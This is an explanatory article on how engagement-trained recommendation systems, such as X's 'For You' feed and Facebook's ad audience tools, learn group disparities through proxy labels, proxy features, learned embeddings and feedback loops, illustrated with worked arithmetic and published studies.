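# Proxy-label bias: how recommendation systems trained on engagement learn group disparities

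## What engagement-trained recommendation is and what a proxy label means

Recommendation systems choose which posts, videos, people and advertisements an online platform shows each user, and in what order. Large platforms depend on them because they hold far more material than anyone could look through. Instagram users missed 70% of the posts in their feeds before the platform began ranking them in 2016, according to a company figure quoted in Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (2023), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Most social media platforms now rank items mainly by predicted engagement. Engagement means users' recorded clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. The ranking model is the part of the system that scores each item for each user.

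A proxy label is a measurable outcome that engineers train a model to predict in place of the outcome they care about, which is harder to measure. Engagement is a proxy for, roughly, whether people find the feed worth their time. Proxy-label bias arises when the proxy's error differs between groups. Suppose users click on posts from one racial, religious or gender group less often than the value they place on those posts would suggest. A model that predicts clicks accurately will then rank that group's posts too low, even if its inputs don't include anyone's race, religion or sex.

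### One post's way through a feed

X, formerly Twitter, is a convenient example because it has published much of the code behind its "For You" feed. According to the documentation it released in May (X, 2026), the system first gathers candidate posts when a viewer opens the app. Some come from accounts the viewer follows. Others come from a search across the whole platform, in which the software converts the viewer's past activity and every post into long lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the viewer's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the viewer has already seen and posts from blocked or muted accounts. A post that drops out here is never ranked, so a group can lose reach before ranking begins.

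For each remaining post, the ranking model estimates the probability that this viewer will take each of a range of actions. The May documentation lists 15 of them, including liking, replying, reposting, lingering on the post, muting the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

score = Σ (weight of action × predicted probability of action)

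Welcome actions have positive weights, and actions such as blocking or reporting have negative ones. Antipov (2026) reported in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like") that X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the August code, gives 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take that action, not the number of likes or reports a post has already collected. Reports have a large negative weight because they are so rare that their predicted probability is tiny.

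This example uses invented probabilities and only three of the actions. The model predicts that a viewer has a 4% chance of liking the post, a 1% chance of replying and a 0.01% chance of reporting it. The score is 0.5 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.01 − 234 × 0.0001, or about 0.047. For a second viewer, the predicted chances of a like and a reply are half as large, but the chance of a report is the same. The score is then about 0.012, roughly a quarter of the first. The effect on the post's position depends on the scores of the posts it competes with.

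According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the system then cuts the score of an author's second post in the same feed to 62.5% and multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the viewer does not follow by 0.75. It then sorts the list. Of a few thousand candidates, 50 remain after scoring and 35 appear in the feed. The platform logs what the viewer does with those posts and uses the records as training data, so one model's rankings influence what the next model learns.

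The weights change over time, so any published value describes the system only at a particular time. Mick's *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's commentary on successive releases of the code, reported in early December 2026 that a like now counted for 0.708 and that the weight on "not interested" had moved from −43.2 in August to −55.72.

### Why platforms predict engagement

A platform wants its users to be satisfied, to come back and to see advertisements. Its engineers have no good way to measure how placing one post above another, for one user at one moment, affects any of those aims. But they can measure engagement with every post they show, usually within seconds, which gives them plenty of data. Narayanan calculates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years, watching videos of 20 seconds on average and skipping half of them, leaves a record of responses to more than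 half a million videos. YouTube's researchers said in 2016 that they trained on what people watched, rather than on thumbs-up ratings or surveys, because they had orders of magnitude more viewing data.

The choice of proxy label can cause problems even without group bias. Until 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and misleading or sexualized thumbnails spread across the site. It then switched to expected watch time. In 2018, Facebook introduced a score called "meaningful social interactions", hoping to favor friends and family over brands and media. The score counted a reshare 30 times as much as a like. By 2019, the company had found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful material, and in 2020 it cut the reshare weight to 1.5. Better predictions would not have helped in either case, because the models were already predicting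 the responses the companies had chosen to reward.

In *Automating Automaticity*, Agan, Davenport and colleagues (2023) trace the problem to an assumption most such systems share, that what people choose is what they want. Behavioral economists have long had reasons to doubt this. A person scrolling quickly responds by reflex and might have chosen differently after a moment's thought. Agan and colleagues argue that prejudice is one of the influences on these quick responses, and they build a formal model of how it passes from clicks into rankings.

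### Proxy labels and proxy features

The word "proxy" has a second use in this field that is easy to confuse with the first. A proxy label is a wrong target for the model to predict, while a proxy feature is an input, such as a name, a dialect or a set of followers, that carries information about a protected trait the model does not have. Protected traits are characteristics, such as race, sex or religion, where the law or common ethics forbids unequal treatment based on them.

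Netflix is a well-known example of proxy features. Some Black users complained that the site was choosing thumbnails by race, for example by advertising a film with a picture of two minor characters who were Black. Netflix replied that it does not ask users for their race. Narayanan sees no contradiction, because what people watch correlates to some degree with race, so a model can reconstruct the category, or something close to it, from viewing history alone.

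heise's *X Releases Timeline Algorithm* reports that the ranking system Twitter published in 2023 used hundreds of features that engineers had defined by hand, such as an author's follower count or whether a post contained images. Engineers could at least inspect that list of inputs. X's current model works mainly from the sequence of each user's past engagements, and nobody can go through that sequence and remove the entries that reveal race or religion.

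### A wrong target in health care

A clear example of a proxy label comes from American hospitals. Health systems there use commercial algorithms to find patients for care programs that offer dedicated nurses and extra appointments, which are meant for the people with the greatest health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product. Its developers had trained it to predict the next year's medical costs and had left race out of the inputs. The researchers obtained its scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with the patients' medical records and bills.

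Black and White patients with the same score went on to cost roughly the same, so the algorithm treated the two groups alike on its own target. But the Black patients were sicker. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically selected patients for the program, they had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average, 26.3% more than the White patients' 3.8. The gap arose because the health system spent $1,801 less a year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues point to practical barriers that keep poorer patients from care, mistrust, and how doctors perceive and treat Black patients. In their simulation, closing the health gap would have raised the Black share of automatically selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

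Working with the manufacturer, the researchers replaced cost as the label with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health. They kept the same kind of data and the same training process, with race still excluded. In the manufacturer's national data, which covered about 3.7 million patients, Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores with the original label. With the new label, the excess fell to 7,758, a reduction of 84%.

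Proxy features probably still played a part. The model was trained to predict costs, and its inputs included detailed costs from the previous year, which it could use to predict the spending gap. A model with only patients' illnesses as input would have had to give patients with identical illnesses the same score, whatever the hospital had spent on them.

Clicks usually track what users value, much as health care costs usually track illness, and problems arise when they don't. Obermeyer and colleagues could check the algorithm against diagnoses and blood tests, but no such test exists for how much someone values a post. Researchers have to ask users instead, and Agan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can know a person's true preferences for certain.

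### When a disparity is evidence of bias

Reach is the number of different people a platform shows an item to. An impression is a single showing, so a user who sees a post three times adds three to its impressions but only one to its reach. A group disparity in reach is a difference between groups in the average reach of their posts. Agan and colleagues measure a related difference within a single feed, the average gap in rank between posts by people who share the viewer's relevant trait (own-group members) and posts by people who do not (out-group members).

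A disparity on either measure does not establish bias, because groups may differ in what they write about, how often and when they post, whether they prefer video or text, how many followers they have, and how large the audience is for their language or subject. For example, X discounts posts from accounts the viewer does not follow, and authors with few followers depend on reaching those viewers. If authors in one group have fewer followers on average, their posts will tend to reach fewer people even when every viewer responds to both groups in the same way.

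Chance also affects how many views a post gets. An account's most viewed video has on average 64 times as many views as its median video on TikTok, and 40 times as many on YouTube, according to a 2022 paper that Narayanan cites. The creator's group is the same across all of an account's videos, so it can't explain this spread. Comparing two creators or a handful of posts is therefore weak evidence of how a platform treats their groups.

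Comparing authors who have the same number of followers and write on the same topics removes some innocent explanations for a disparity, but it can also remove part of the bias. If a system has shown one group's posts to fewer people for years, that group will have gained fewer followers, and a study that holds follower counts equal will leave out that earlier harm. Researchers have to decide which differences are legitimate before they can say how much disparity is left to explain.

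Raw totals can also hide a bias. In the study by Obermeyer and colleagues, Black patients made up 11.9% of the hospital sample and 17.7% of those the algorithm selected automatically, so it appeared to favor them. The researchers found the bias only when they compared how ill patients with the same score were. The equivalent test for a feed is whether posts that a viewer values equally receive the same placement regardless of their authors' group.

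A sincere preference for in-group posts is the hard case. If users on reflection did get less from out-group posts, a ranking that placed those posts lower would reflect what users want, and the label would not be at fault in the framework of Agan and colleagues. Whether a platform should serve such a preference is a separate ethical question that better measurement will not resolve.

### Three questions for the evidence

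An experiment can test whether users respond differently to the same content from different groups by changing only the apparent author. However, participants usually know they are in a study and may behave differently in their own feeds.

Published code cannot show whether the ranking model learns the difference. *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, notes that biases no longer appear directly in X's source code and are now inside the trained model. Finding them requires access to the model or a large number of its rankings, along with some measure of what users wanted to see.

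A ranking can preserve, shrink or widen a gap in clicks between groups, and repeated retraining can change the gap again. To tell which has happened, researchers need to know the size of the gap both in users' own responses and in what the platform shows them, but people outside the platform can seldom observe both.

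## How a model learns group patterns it was never given

A group's lower click rate can affect its rankings only if the ranking model's inputs carry some information about who belongs to the group. They usually do, even after engineers delete the trait itself. The theory of Agan and colleagues starts earlier, with the clicks.

### A penalty on out-group posts

The formal model follows one viewer down a ranked list. Each post has ordinary features, such as its length and topic, and a value g, which is 1 if the author belongs to the viewer's out-group and 0 otherwise. Each post would also give the viewer some utility, u, meaning its worth to that viewer on careful consideration. The platform records only clicks, which depend on utility and on a penalty b that applies only to out-group posts:

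probability of a click = logistic(u × (1 − b × g))

The logistic function turns any number into a probability, with zero becoming 50%. Drawing on psychological research into snap judgments, Agan and colleagues assume that the penalty b is larger when people choose fast than when they choose slowly. The penalty for slow choices can be zero, but people can also be prejudiced after reflection.

The formula has a flaw. Multiplying u by (1 − b) moves it toward zero, which lowers the chance of a click only when u is positive. If viewers click on one post in twenty, u must be about −2.94. A penalty of 0.2 then shrinks it to −2.36 and raises the click rate of out-group posts from 5% to 8.7%, the opposite of what the theory requires. Subtracting the penalty avoids this:

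probability of a click = logistic(u − b × g)

The quantity in brackets is now the log-odds of a click, the natural logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click. If viewers value two posts equally and would click on each 5.0% of the time if they ignored the author, a penalty of 0.2 cuts the out-group post's rate to about 4.1%. If viewers slowed down and the penalty fell to 0.05, the rate would be about 4.8%. These penalties are invented, and finding out whether haste increases real ones requires laboratory tests.

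### From clicks to rankings

Let D be the number of places by which own-group posts outrank out-group posts on average. Agan and colleagues compare D for several ways of ranking the same posts. It is smallest when the ranking follows utility, larger when it follows clicks that people made slowly, and larger again when it follows clicks they made fast:

D(utility) < D(slow clicks) < D(fast clicks)

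A platform can't rank a new post by its click rate, because the post doesn't have one yet. It has to use a prediction, which is in effect the average click rate of similar posts in the past. Agan and colleagues argue that this step adds to the disparity:

D(utility) < D(clicks) < D(predicted clicks)

When a model averages clicks across viewers, it can penalize out-group posts even in the feeds of viewers who show no bias. Suppose eight out of ten viewers click on 5% of posts from any group, while the other two click on only 3% of out-group posts. A model that can't tell the ten apart predicts a 4.6% click rate for out-group posts in everyone's feed. This marks those posts down for the eight unbiased viewers, and gives the two biased viewers a milder markdown than their own clicks would produce.

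The model also averages across posts. If viewers avoid out-group authors' posts only when the posts are about politics, a model that doesn't separate topics will reduce the reach of those authors' cooking posts too. A model with a long record of each viewer and a detailed description of each post will average less, but every prediction about a new post depends on averaging to some extent.

### Taking the trait away

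So far the model has had g among its inputs. The obvious remedy is to delete it.

Suppose that viewers click on 5% of own-group posts and 4% of out-group posts, and that each group writes half of all posts. Half of all posts contain a marker, such as a dialect word. Out-group authors write 80% of the posts with the marker and 20% of the posts without it. The marker itself has no effect on clicks.

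Posts with the marker will get clicks at a rate of 0.8 × 4% + 0.2 × 5%, or 4.2%, and posts without it at a rate of 4.8%. A model that has never received g therefore learns a penalty of 0.6 percentage points on the marker, and its predictions for both sets of posts are correct on average. However, it underestimates the click rate for own-group authors who use the marker (4.2% predicted, 5% actual) and overestimates it for out-group authors who don't (4.8% predicted, 4% actual).

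Deleting the trait in this example reduced the gap between the groups from 1 point to 0.36, with average predictions of 4.68% for own-group posts and 4.32% for out-group posts. But platforms have far more than one marker. With two markers like this one, occurring independently within each group, the gap would be 0.53 points, and with five it would be 0.81. Agan and colleagues note that a model can express bias against an out-group only if its inputs at least partly reveal who belongs to it, and a large platform's inputs usually do.

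### Learned embeddings

Some of these markers were never chosen by an engineer. Collaborative filtering, a standard method in recommendation, predicts how a person will respond to an item from the responses of people with similar histories. In its most common form, the software gives each user and each item an embedding, a list of numbers. To predict a response, it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products. Training adjusts the numbers until the predictions match past responses as closely as possible, and nobody decides what any entry stands for.

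A single entry can reproduce the penalty described above. Suppose training sets this entry to +1 for viewers from one group and posts by its members, and to −1 for viewers and posts from the other group. The product of the viewer's and post's values is then +1 when viewer and author belong to the same group and −1 when they don't. If the model scales this product by 0.1, own-group posts gain 0.1 in log-odds and out-group posts lose 0.1, a difference of 0.2. Training will tend to find such a pattern whenever it reduces prediction error, even though the data contain no group labels. In practice the pattern is usually spread over many entries and mixed with ordinary differences in taste, so deleting a single entry won't remove it.

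*Transferable Fairness for Cold-Start Recommendation* (2023) gives an example from job recommendation. If discrimination has pushed women into low-paid jobs more often than men, the training data will pair many women with low-paid jobs. The users' embeddings can encode this association even when gender is not an input, and the system will then recommend low-paid jobs to women.

*Fair Division Without Disparate Impact* (2019) tested for such patterns in MovieLens, a public dataset of about a million film ratings by about 6,000 users. The researchers built embeddings from the ratings alone, then trained a small neural network to guess users' gender from them. The network reached an AUC of about 0.76. AUC is the probability that a model correctly tells apart two randomly chosen people, one from each group, so random guessing would score 0.5. The researchers also ran the films' embeddings through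 the same network and found strong gender stereotypes in them.

Even a system's output can reveal users' gender. *Multi-Scenario User Profile Construction via Recommendation Lists* (2026) inferred gender from recommendations alone, with up to 76% accuracy on MovieLens and 65% on data from the music service LastFM. These figures are less impressive than they look, because most MovieLens users are men, so always guessing "male" would also be right most of the time.

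The studies so far concern viewers, but own-group bias also requires information about authors, and text is one source of it. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026), which examines language embeddings in recommendation systems, cites earlier work that recovered sensitive attributes from a text's embedding without access to the text.

Successfully guessing a trait from an embedding shows that the embedding contains information about the trait, but not that the ranking model uses that information or uses it against anyone. For example, a music service may need something close to age to recommend songs well, and using it may help the service work equally well for every age group.

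### How much ordinary behavior reveals

*Private traits and attributes are predictable from digital records of human behavior* (Kosinski, Stillwell and Graepel, 2013) gave an early indication of how much a model can infer about people's traits from their Facebook Likes. The study covered 58,466 American volunteers who had shared their Facebook profiles and an average of 170 Likes each. Kosinski and his colleagues arranged the Likes in a table of users by liked pages and compressed it to 100 numbers per user, with a technique closely related to collaborative filtering. They then fitted simple statistical models to predict each trait from those numbers, and tested the models on people left out of the fitting.

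The AUC was 0.95 for telling African American from white users, 0.93 for men from women, and 0.82 for Christians from Muslims. An AUC of 0.95 means that, given one random user from each group, the model would rank the pair correctly 95% of the time. People often misquote it as the share of users whose race the model named correctly. The researchers had no record of anyone's race. They assigned it by looking at the profile pictures of 7,000 randomly selected users, so the model was predicting how people appeared to them.

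Removing explicitly gay pages from the data would not have made much difference, because fewer than 5% of the users whom Kosinski and colleagues classed as gay had liked one. Their model relied on popular pages, such as Britney Spears's, each of which was only weakly predictive. It had to be trained on users whose group was already known, but a ranking model doesn't need those labels because it only predicts clicks.

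Facebook later built such categories itself, without asking users for their race. It inferred "ethnic affinity" groups from what people liked, posted and engaged with, and let advertisers target them. Matthew, Miller and Tucker (2024), in *Algorithmic Bias and Historical Injustice*, bought ads aimed at these groups in August 2017 and reached more than 531,000 users aged 20 to 29. Across 192 media markets, each group's ads reached more people where the census counted more young people of that race or ethnicity.

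Relative to the local Black population, ads aimed at the African American group reached more people in states where slavery was legal in 1861 than in other states. The researchers found no such pattern for the other groups. Matthew and colleagues attribute the difference to culture. In those states, the content Black users engaged with differed more from what everyone else engaged with, which made them easier to identify. If a ranking model learns a penalty through similar signals, the penalty will most affect group members with the most distinctive habits and have little effect on those whose tastes resemble the majority's.

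### Facebook's audiences without protected traits

A lawsuit settlement made it possible to test the effect of removing user traits from a working system. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool took a list of people from an advertiser and found other users who resembled them. The National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued the company in 2018 over discrimination in housing ads. In the 2019 settlement, Facebook agreed to offer a modified version for housing, job and credit ads, called Special Ad Audiences, which did not use age, gender, relationship status, religious and political views, school, interests or zip code.

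Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, compared Lookalike Audiences and Special Ad Audiences in late 2019. They uploaded lists of 10,000 New York voters with seven different shares of men, had each tool build an audience from each list, and targeted every audience with the same neutral ad for Google's search engine. When the list was all women, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the ad with Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% with Special Ad Audiences. When the list was all men, men made up over 99% and over 95%, respectively.

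These percentages also reflect ad delivery, the platform's choice of which eligible users see an ad. When the source list was half men, about 70% of the people in the Lookalike audience who saw the ad were men. But delivery affected both tools, so it can't explain why removing gender made so little difference.

Facebook doesn't report the race of the people an ad reaches, so Sapiezynski and colleagues used its estimates of audience size. They gave each tool a list of 10,000 Black voters from North Carolina and calculated how many people from two much larger lists of the state's voters, one Black and one white, were in the resulting audience. The Lookalike audience contained 61.0% of the active users on the Black list and 16.0% of those on the white list. The Special Ad audience contained 62.3% and 12.3%, so removing the traits had not narrowed the gap. Most members of these audiences were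 on neither list, and their race is unknown. A separate study of both tools in January 2020 and January 2021, *How Facebook’s Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, also found that their audiences skewed toward whichever racial group dominated the original list.

The remaining inputs carried nearly the same information as the deleted ones. The researchers didn't accuse Facebook of breaking the settlement or building the tool badly. For a ranking model, the closest equivalent to an advertiser's list is the set of people who clicked on a post. These experiments show how well a system can recover a trait from a very strong signal. Ordinary click data will usually give a weaker one, because the people who click on a post rarely all belong to one group.

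### How sorting enlarges a small gap

Rankings depend only on which post has the higher score, and this can turn a small difference in clicks into a large difference in position. Agan and colleagues illustrate the point with a simplified model in which a post's click rate is the sum of four parts:

click rate = average + group gap + predictable part + unpredictable part

The predictable part comes from features the model has, such as topic, and the unpredictable part comes from everything else that makes one post more attractive than another, such as a good joke. In the simulation, the average click rate is 50% and the gap between groups is 1 percentage point. The standard deviation is 1 point for the predictable part and 5 points for the unpredictable part.

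If the platform could rank a random own-group post and a random out-group post by their true click rates, the own-group post would come first about 55% of the time, because other differences between posts would usually outweigh the 1-point gap. A model's predictions preserve that gap but leave out the differences the model can't predict. With less variation to outweigh the gap, the own-group post comes first about 76% of the time.

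Among 100 candidate posts, half from each group, the average difference in position grows from between five and six places to 26. The effect matters most at the top of the list because users see little else. With many candidates, own-group posts would fill about 59% of the top tenth if ranked by true click rates and about 87% if ranked by predictions.

This calculation assumes that the model is given each author's group. If it has only the dialect marker from the earlier example, the average gap in predictions shrinks to 0.36 points, but the own-group post still ranks higher in about 60% of pairs. Deleting the trait would leave the ranking more skewed than one based on true click rates.

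The effect is smaller when the model can predict more about individual posts. A model that could recognize a good joke, for example, would predict more of the variation in clicks, and its rankings would more closely match the true click rates. Magnification should therefore be worst for new posts and for systems with crude information about content.

One result in the Facebook study is consistent with this kind of sharpening. Sapiezynski and colleagues gave Special Ad Audiences a list of about 11,000 accounts that matched Facebook staff email addresses, and then ran a generic job ad. Facebook reported that 63% of its employees were men, but 88% of the people who saw the ad were men. When the list contained random users instead, 54% were men. This was a single experiment, and the matched accounts may not have been typical of the workforce.

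Averaging also makes a gap easier to detect in a model's predictions than in the clicks it learned from. Agan and colleagues give this as a reason an algorithm can show bias when its training data seem to show none. But with only 50 posts in their simulation, the measured difference between the two groups has a standard error of 1.4 points, more than the true gap of 1. A model fitted to those posts may learn a gap that is mostly luck or runs the wrong way, then apply it consistently to every post it scores, so a statistically significant gap in its predictions would not prove that users had any bias.

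### Disparities without prejudice

Group differences in reach can also arise without anyone penalizing authors for their group. One cause is that a model trained to minimize its total error fits the larger group better, because errors on that group add more to the total. Sapiezynski and colleagues cite earlier research showing this effect.

Suppose that 90% of viewers belong to a majority and 10% to a minority, and that the model can't tell them apart. Majority viewers click on a certain kind of post 2% of the time and minority viewers click on it 8% of the time, perhaps because it is about a festival that only the minority celebrates. The model predicts the average, 2.6%, for everyone. A competing post that both groups click on 4% of the time will rank higher in every feed, including the feeds of minority viewers, who prefer the festival post. If minority authors write most of the festival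 posts, those authors lose reach because the two groups of viewers have different tastes.

Here the model would do better if it could infer the viewer's group, because it could then show festival posts to the people who want them. To the extent that hiding the trait works, it reduces a disparity caused by prejudice, but it can increase one caused by majority tastes. A platform can have both kinds of disparity at once.

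Small groups also generate less data. If a type of post has a click rate of 5%, an estimate based on 20,000 impressions has a standard error of about 0.15 percentage points, while one based on 200 has a standard error of about 1.5. Engineers commonly design models to pull estimates toward the overall average, more strongly when the sample is small. For example, a model might add 1,000 hypothetical impressions at the overall average click rate of 3% to the data for each type of post. It would then predict a click rate of about 5.9% for a type that earned clicks on 6% of 20,000 impressions, but only 3.5% for a type that earned clicks on 6% of 200.

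This caution is sensible for any single estimate, and it helps unpopular posts as much as it hurts popular ones. But feeds put posts with high predictions at the top, and a small group's best posts are less likely to get them.

### Whether the model only reflects preferences

A defender of engagement ranking could accept this arithmetic and still deny that it describes a bias, arguing that viewers sincerely prefer posts from their own group. Even the magnification would then be defensible, because a platform that has only predictions to go on serves its users best by sorting posts by those predictions.

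People can click mindlessly, as Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues point out in *The Inversion Problem* (2023). In *Algorithms as A Vehicle to Reflective Equilibrium* (2025), Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues describe each choice as the one a person would have made after careful thought, plus an error. Recommendation systems rely on the implicit assumption that these errors average out to zero among similar people facing similar choices. That may well be true of accidental clicks, but a habit of scrolling past out-group names doesn't average out, because it pushes in the same direction every time. Collecting more data then gives a more precise estimate of the wrong quantity, and Ludwig, Mullainathan and colleagues warn that predicting people's mistakes more accurately may amplify them.

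Considered preferences are still hard to measure, which weakens this reply. Ludwig and colleagues suggest giving a small random sample of users new information or a different framing, and treating their choices as considered if they don't change. They call the test imperfect, and a choice based on settled prejudice would pass it. Another option is to ask users to rate posts. Agan and colleagues did this in their audits of Facebook and based a proposed correction on such ratings, but people may give the answers they think they should.

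A difference between fast and slow choices does not prove that the fast ones were mistakes. Agan and colleagues reason that if an author's name told people something useful about an item, it would matter to them in slow choices as well as rushed ones. But someone with plenty of time can read the item and has less need of the name, so relying on the name in a hurry might be a reasonable shortcut. Agan and colleagues were still studying such choices in 2025, when they registered further online experiments.

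Pooling is a problem for the defense whatever these measurements show. Suppose the two viewers in the earlier example who clicked less on out-group posts sincerely preferred other posts. The model would still mark out-group posts down for the other eight, who didn't have that preference and had never clicked as if they did.

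## How feedback loops turn small differences in response into large differences in reach

Each ranking model affects which posts users see and click, and those clicks train the next model. This feedback loop can start from a small difference, such as a slightly lower click rate on out-group posts, which a model has learned to predict from names, dialects or past behavior. The loop may then hold the difference steady, enlarge it or push one group out of the feed, depending on how the platform turns clicks into exposure.

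### One gap, three rules

Suppose viewers always click on 5.0% of posts from group A and 4.5% of posts from group B, and each group starts with half of all impressions. After each round, the platform uses that round's clicks to divide the next round's impressions between the groups.

A count rule gives each group impressions in proportion to the clicks its posts received. Under this rule, the ratio of group B's impressions to group A's starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 every round. After ten rounds the ratio is 0.35, and B has about 26% of impressions. A rate rule divides impressions in proportion to clicks per impression, so B's share settles at 4.5/9.5, or about 47%. A winner-takes-all rule gives every slot to the group with the higher click rate, so B gets none.

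| Group B's share of impressions | Start | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count rule | 50% | 47% | 37% | 26% | 11% |
| Rate rule | 50% | 47% | 47% | 47% | 47% |
| Winner takes all | 50% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The count rule enlarges the gap because a click count depends on how many people saw a group's posts as well as on how they responded. Once B loses impressions, it collects fewer clicks in the next round even though its click rate hasn't changed. The rule also preserves differences in reach that arose by chance. If both groups had a click rate of 5% but A happened to start with 60% of impressions, A would keep 60% indefinitely.

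Past exposure can also partly carry over. Suppose B's next odds equal 0.9 times its current odds raised to a power *a*. Setting *a* to 1 gives the count rule, and setting it to 0 gives the rate rule. For values in between, B's share falls for a while and then levels off, at about 45% when *a* is 0.5 and about 26% when *a* is 0.9. If *a* is above 1, any lead grows even when viewers respond to both groups equally.

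Real feeds mix these rules. A ranking model predicts something close to a click rate, which removes much of the effect of volume. But the platform then sorts posts by these predictions, which is closer to winner-takes-all, although B still gets some slots because individual posts differ. Follower numbers and lists of trending posts work more like counts. The outcome therefore depends on how much past exposure affects a post's score and how steeply exposure rises with the score.

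### Learning only from displayed posts

A platform doesn't observe how viewers would have responded to a post it never displayed. Under winner-takes-all, the model would get no data showing that the click rate on group B's posts had risen to 6%. When a model overrates a group, it displays more of that group's posts, and the weaker response than predicted corrects the error, but underrating a group can last because the model displays fewer of the posts that could correct it.

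Luck matters most at the start. If a platform gave each group 200 trial impressions and then gave every slot to the group with more clicks, Group B would win about 36% of the time, despite its lower click rate. With 20,000 trial impressions each, it would win only about 1% of the time.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated how repeated training affects 100 users with fixed preferences, with ten new items added each round. When they trained the recommenders once, after 50 rounds, similar users' choices became slightly too alike and then recovered. When they retrained in each of 90 rounds, the choices kept converging beyond what users' preferences justified, and users got no extra value. Random recommendation was the only method that avoided this. Users whose choices converged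 most tended to get less value from the system. The simulation had no demographic groups, but it suggests that repeated retraining can serve people with unusual tastes badly.

Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) compared the effects of a feedback loop on men and women in *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*. They ran three recommendation methods for 20 rounds on MovieLens ratings by 4,331 men and 1,709 women, adding simulated choices to the data each round. Popular films took up a growing share of the recommendations under all three methods. Women's recorded genre preferences moved further from their starting point than men's did, toward the average of the original data, in which men had supplied three-quarters of the ratings.

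This result concerns viewers and doesn't measure authors' reach. It also follows partly from the setup, because simulated users picked films based only on their place in the list. A woman in the simulation therefore accepted an unsuitable film as readily as a suitable one.

### Higher positions attract more clicks

People click more on items near the top of a list, even when the order is arbitrary, a tendency called position bias. Chaney and colleagues modeled it by multiplying each user's preference for an item by the item's rank to the power −0.8, which approximates observed click patterns. The product for an item in second place is 57% of what it would be in first place, and in tenth place it is 16%.

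Position bias can produce a gap in click rates even when viewers have no preference between groups. Suppose viewers would click on any post 5% of the time in first place, but group A's posts usually come first and group B's second. With the same discount, the logged click rate will be 5% for A and 2.9% for B. The rate rule can't fix this, because it counts an impression in second place the same as one in first. If viewers also avoid B's posts, those posts lose clicks to both the avoidance and the lower position. Researchers have measured this double penalty on Facebook.

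### Early engagement and wider distribution

A feedback loop can amplify a small difference in click rates within hours if a platform tests each new post on a small audience and promotes the ones that do well. Suppose it shows every post to 100 people and promotes those with at least eight clicks. It would promote about 12.8% of posts with a true click rate of 5.0%, compared with 8.2% of posts with a rate of 4.5%. In this example, a 10% lower click rate leads to 36% fewer promotions.

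Morini, Pansanella and colleagues (2026), in *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility*, tested how far a ranking rule can produce such a loop when users' tastes play no part. They simulated 1,000 accounts over 30 days, with each account commenting on or reacting to posts picked at random from its feed. When the platform ranked everything by accumulated reactions and comments, the correlation between early engagement and later exposure reached 0.98 by the time posts were two hours old. Fewer than 2% of posts and comments appeared in any feed, and 71% of creators had nothing shown at all. Because accounts picked posts at random, the successful posts got ahead through timing and luck.

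The researchers also tried collaborative filtering. The correlation stayed below 0.03, and 99.4% of posts appeared at least once. This probably makes collaborative filtering look safer than it is, because the simulated accounts had no shared tastes for it to detect, whereas real users' histories contain plenty of group patterns. Mansoury and colleagues also tested a user-based collaborative filter, using data from real people, and popular films became more prominent.

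### Followers gained now bring reach later

Followers gained from one post give an account an advantage on the next. *The Effect of Recommendations on Network Structure* (Su, Sharma and Goel, 2016) examines this on Twitter, which launched its "Who to Follow" suggestions on 30 July 2010. It compares the four weeks before the launch with the four weeks after the feature had reached all users. New follows rose from 7.7 million to 9.5 million a day. Accounts with fewer than 10,000 followers gained new ones about 15% faster than before, and those with at least 100,000 about 50% faster.

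Many of Twitter's suggestions were accounts followed by people the user already followed. Su and colleagues proved that, in a random network, this method recommends an account roughly in proportion to its number of followers, so it works much like the count rule. Users were also more likely to accept a suggestion if the account was popular. The study had no control group, although Twitter launched no other major product at the time. It compared accounts by popularity, so it remains unknown whether the feature widened gaps between racial or gender groups.

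*How Social Networking Sites May Discriminate Against Women* (Martineau, 2018) describes research connecting this process to gender on Instagram. Ana-Andreea Stoica and her colleagues at Columbia University collected data on 550,000 users in 2014, before the app began suggesting accounts. Men were 1.2 times as likely to like or comment on men's photos as on women's, while women favored other women by a factor of only 1.1. The researchers then calculated which accounts two common algorithms would have suggested.

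Women made up 54% of the sample. The published figures appear to mean that they made up 48% of the accounts with at least 10 connections, but only 36% or 30%, depending on the algorithm, of the accounts that would have been recommended at least 10 times. The Morning Paper's *Algorithmic glass ceiling in social networks* (2018), a summary of the underlying mathematics, attributes the reversal to men's stronger preference for their own gender, which outweighed women's greater numbers. The algorithms amplified a bias already in the network. The researchers only calculated the recommendations, so nobody observed whether users would have accepted them.

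A group can lose reach this way even if viewers judge its work without bias. Akpinar and Fazelpour (2024), in *Authenticity and exclusion*, simulated a community of 1,000 researchers, 20% of them from a minority. Both groups were equally interested in professional posts, but they had different outside interests and were more likely to follow their own members. The ranking method, modeled on one of Twitter's, favored authors the viewer had interacted with before. Over 10,000 steps, professional posts by minority authors appeared 72% as often as those by majority authors, and the gap widened with time. When authors from the other group posted about their outside interests, viewers interacted less, which lowered the ranking of those authors' professional posts.

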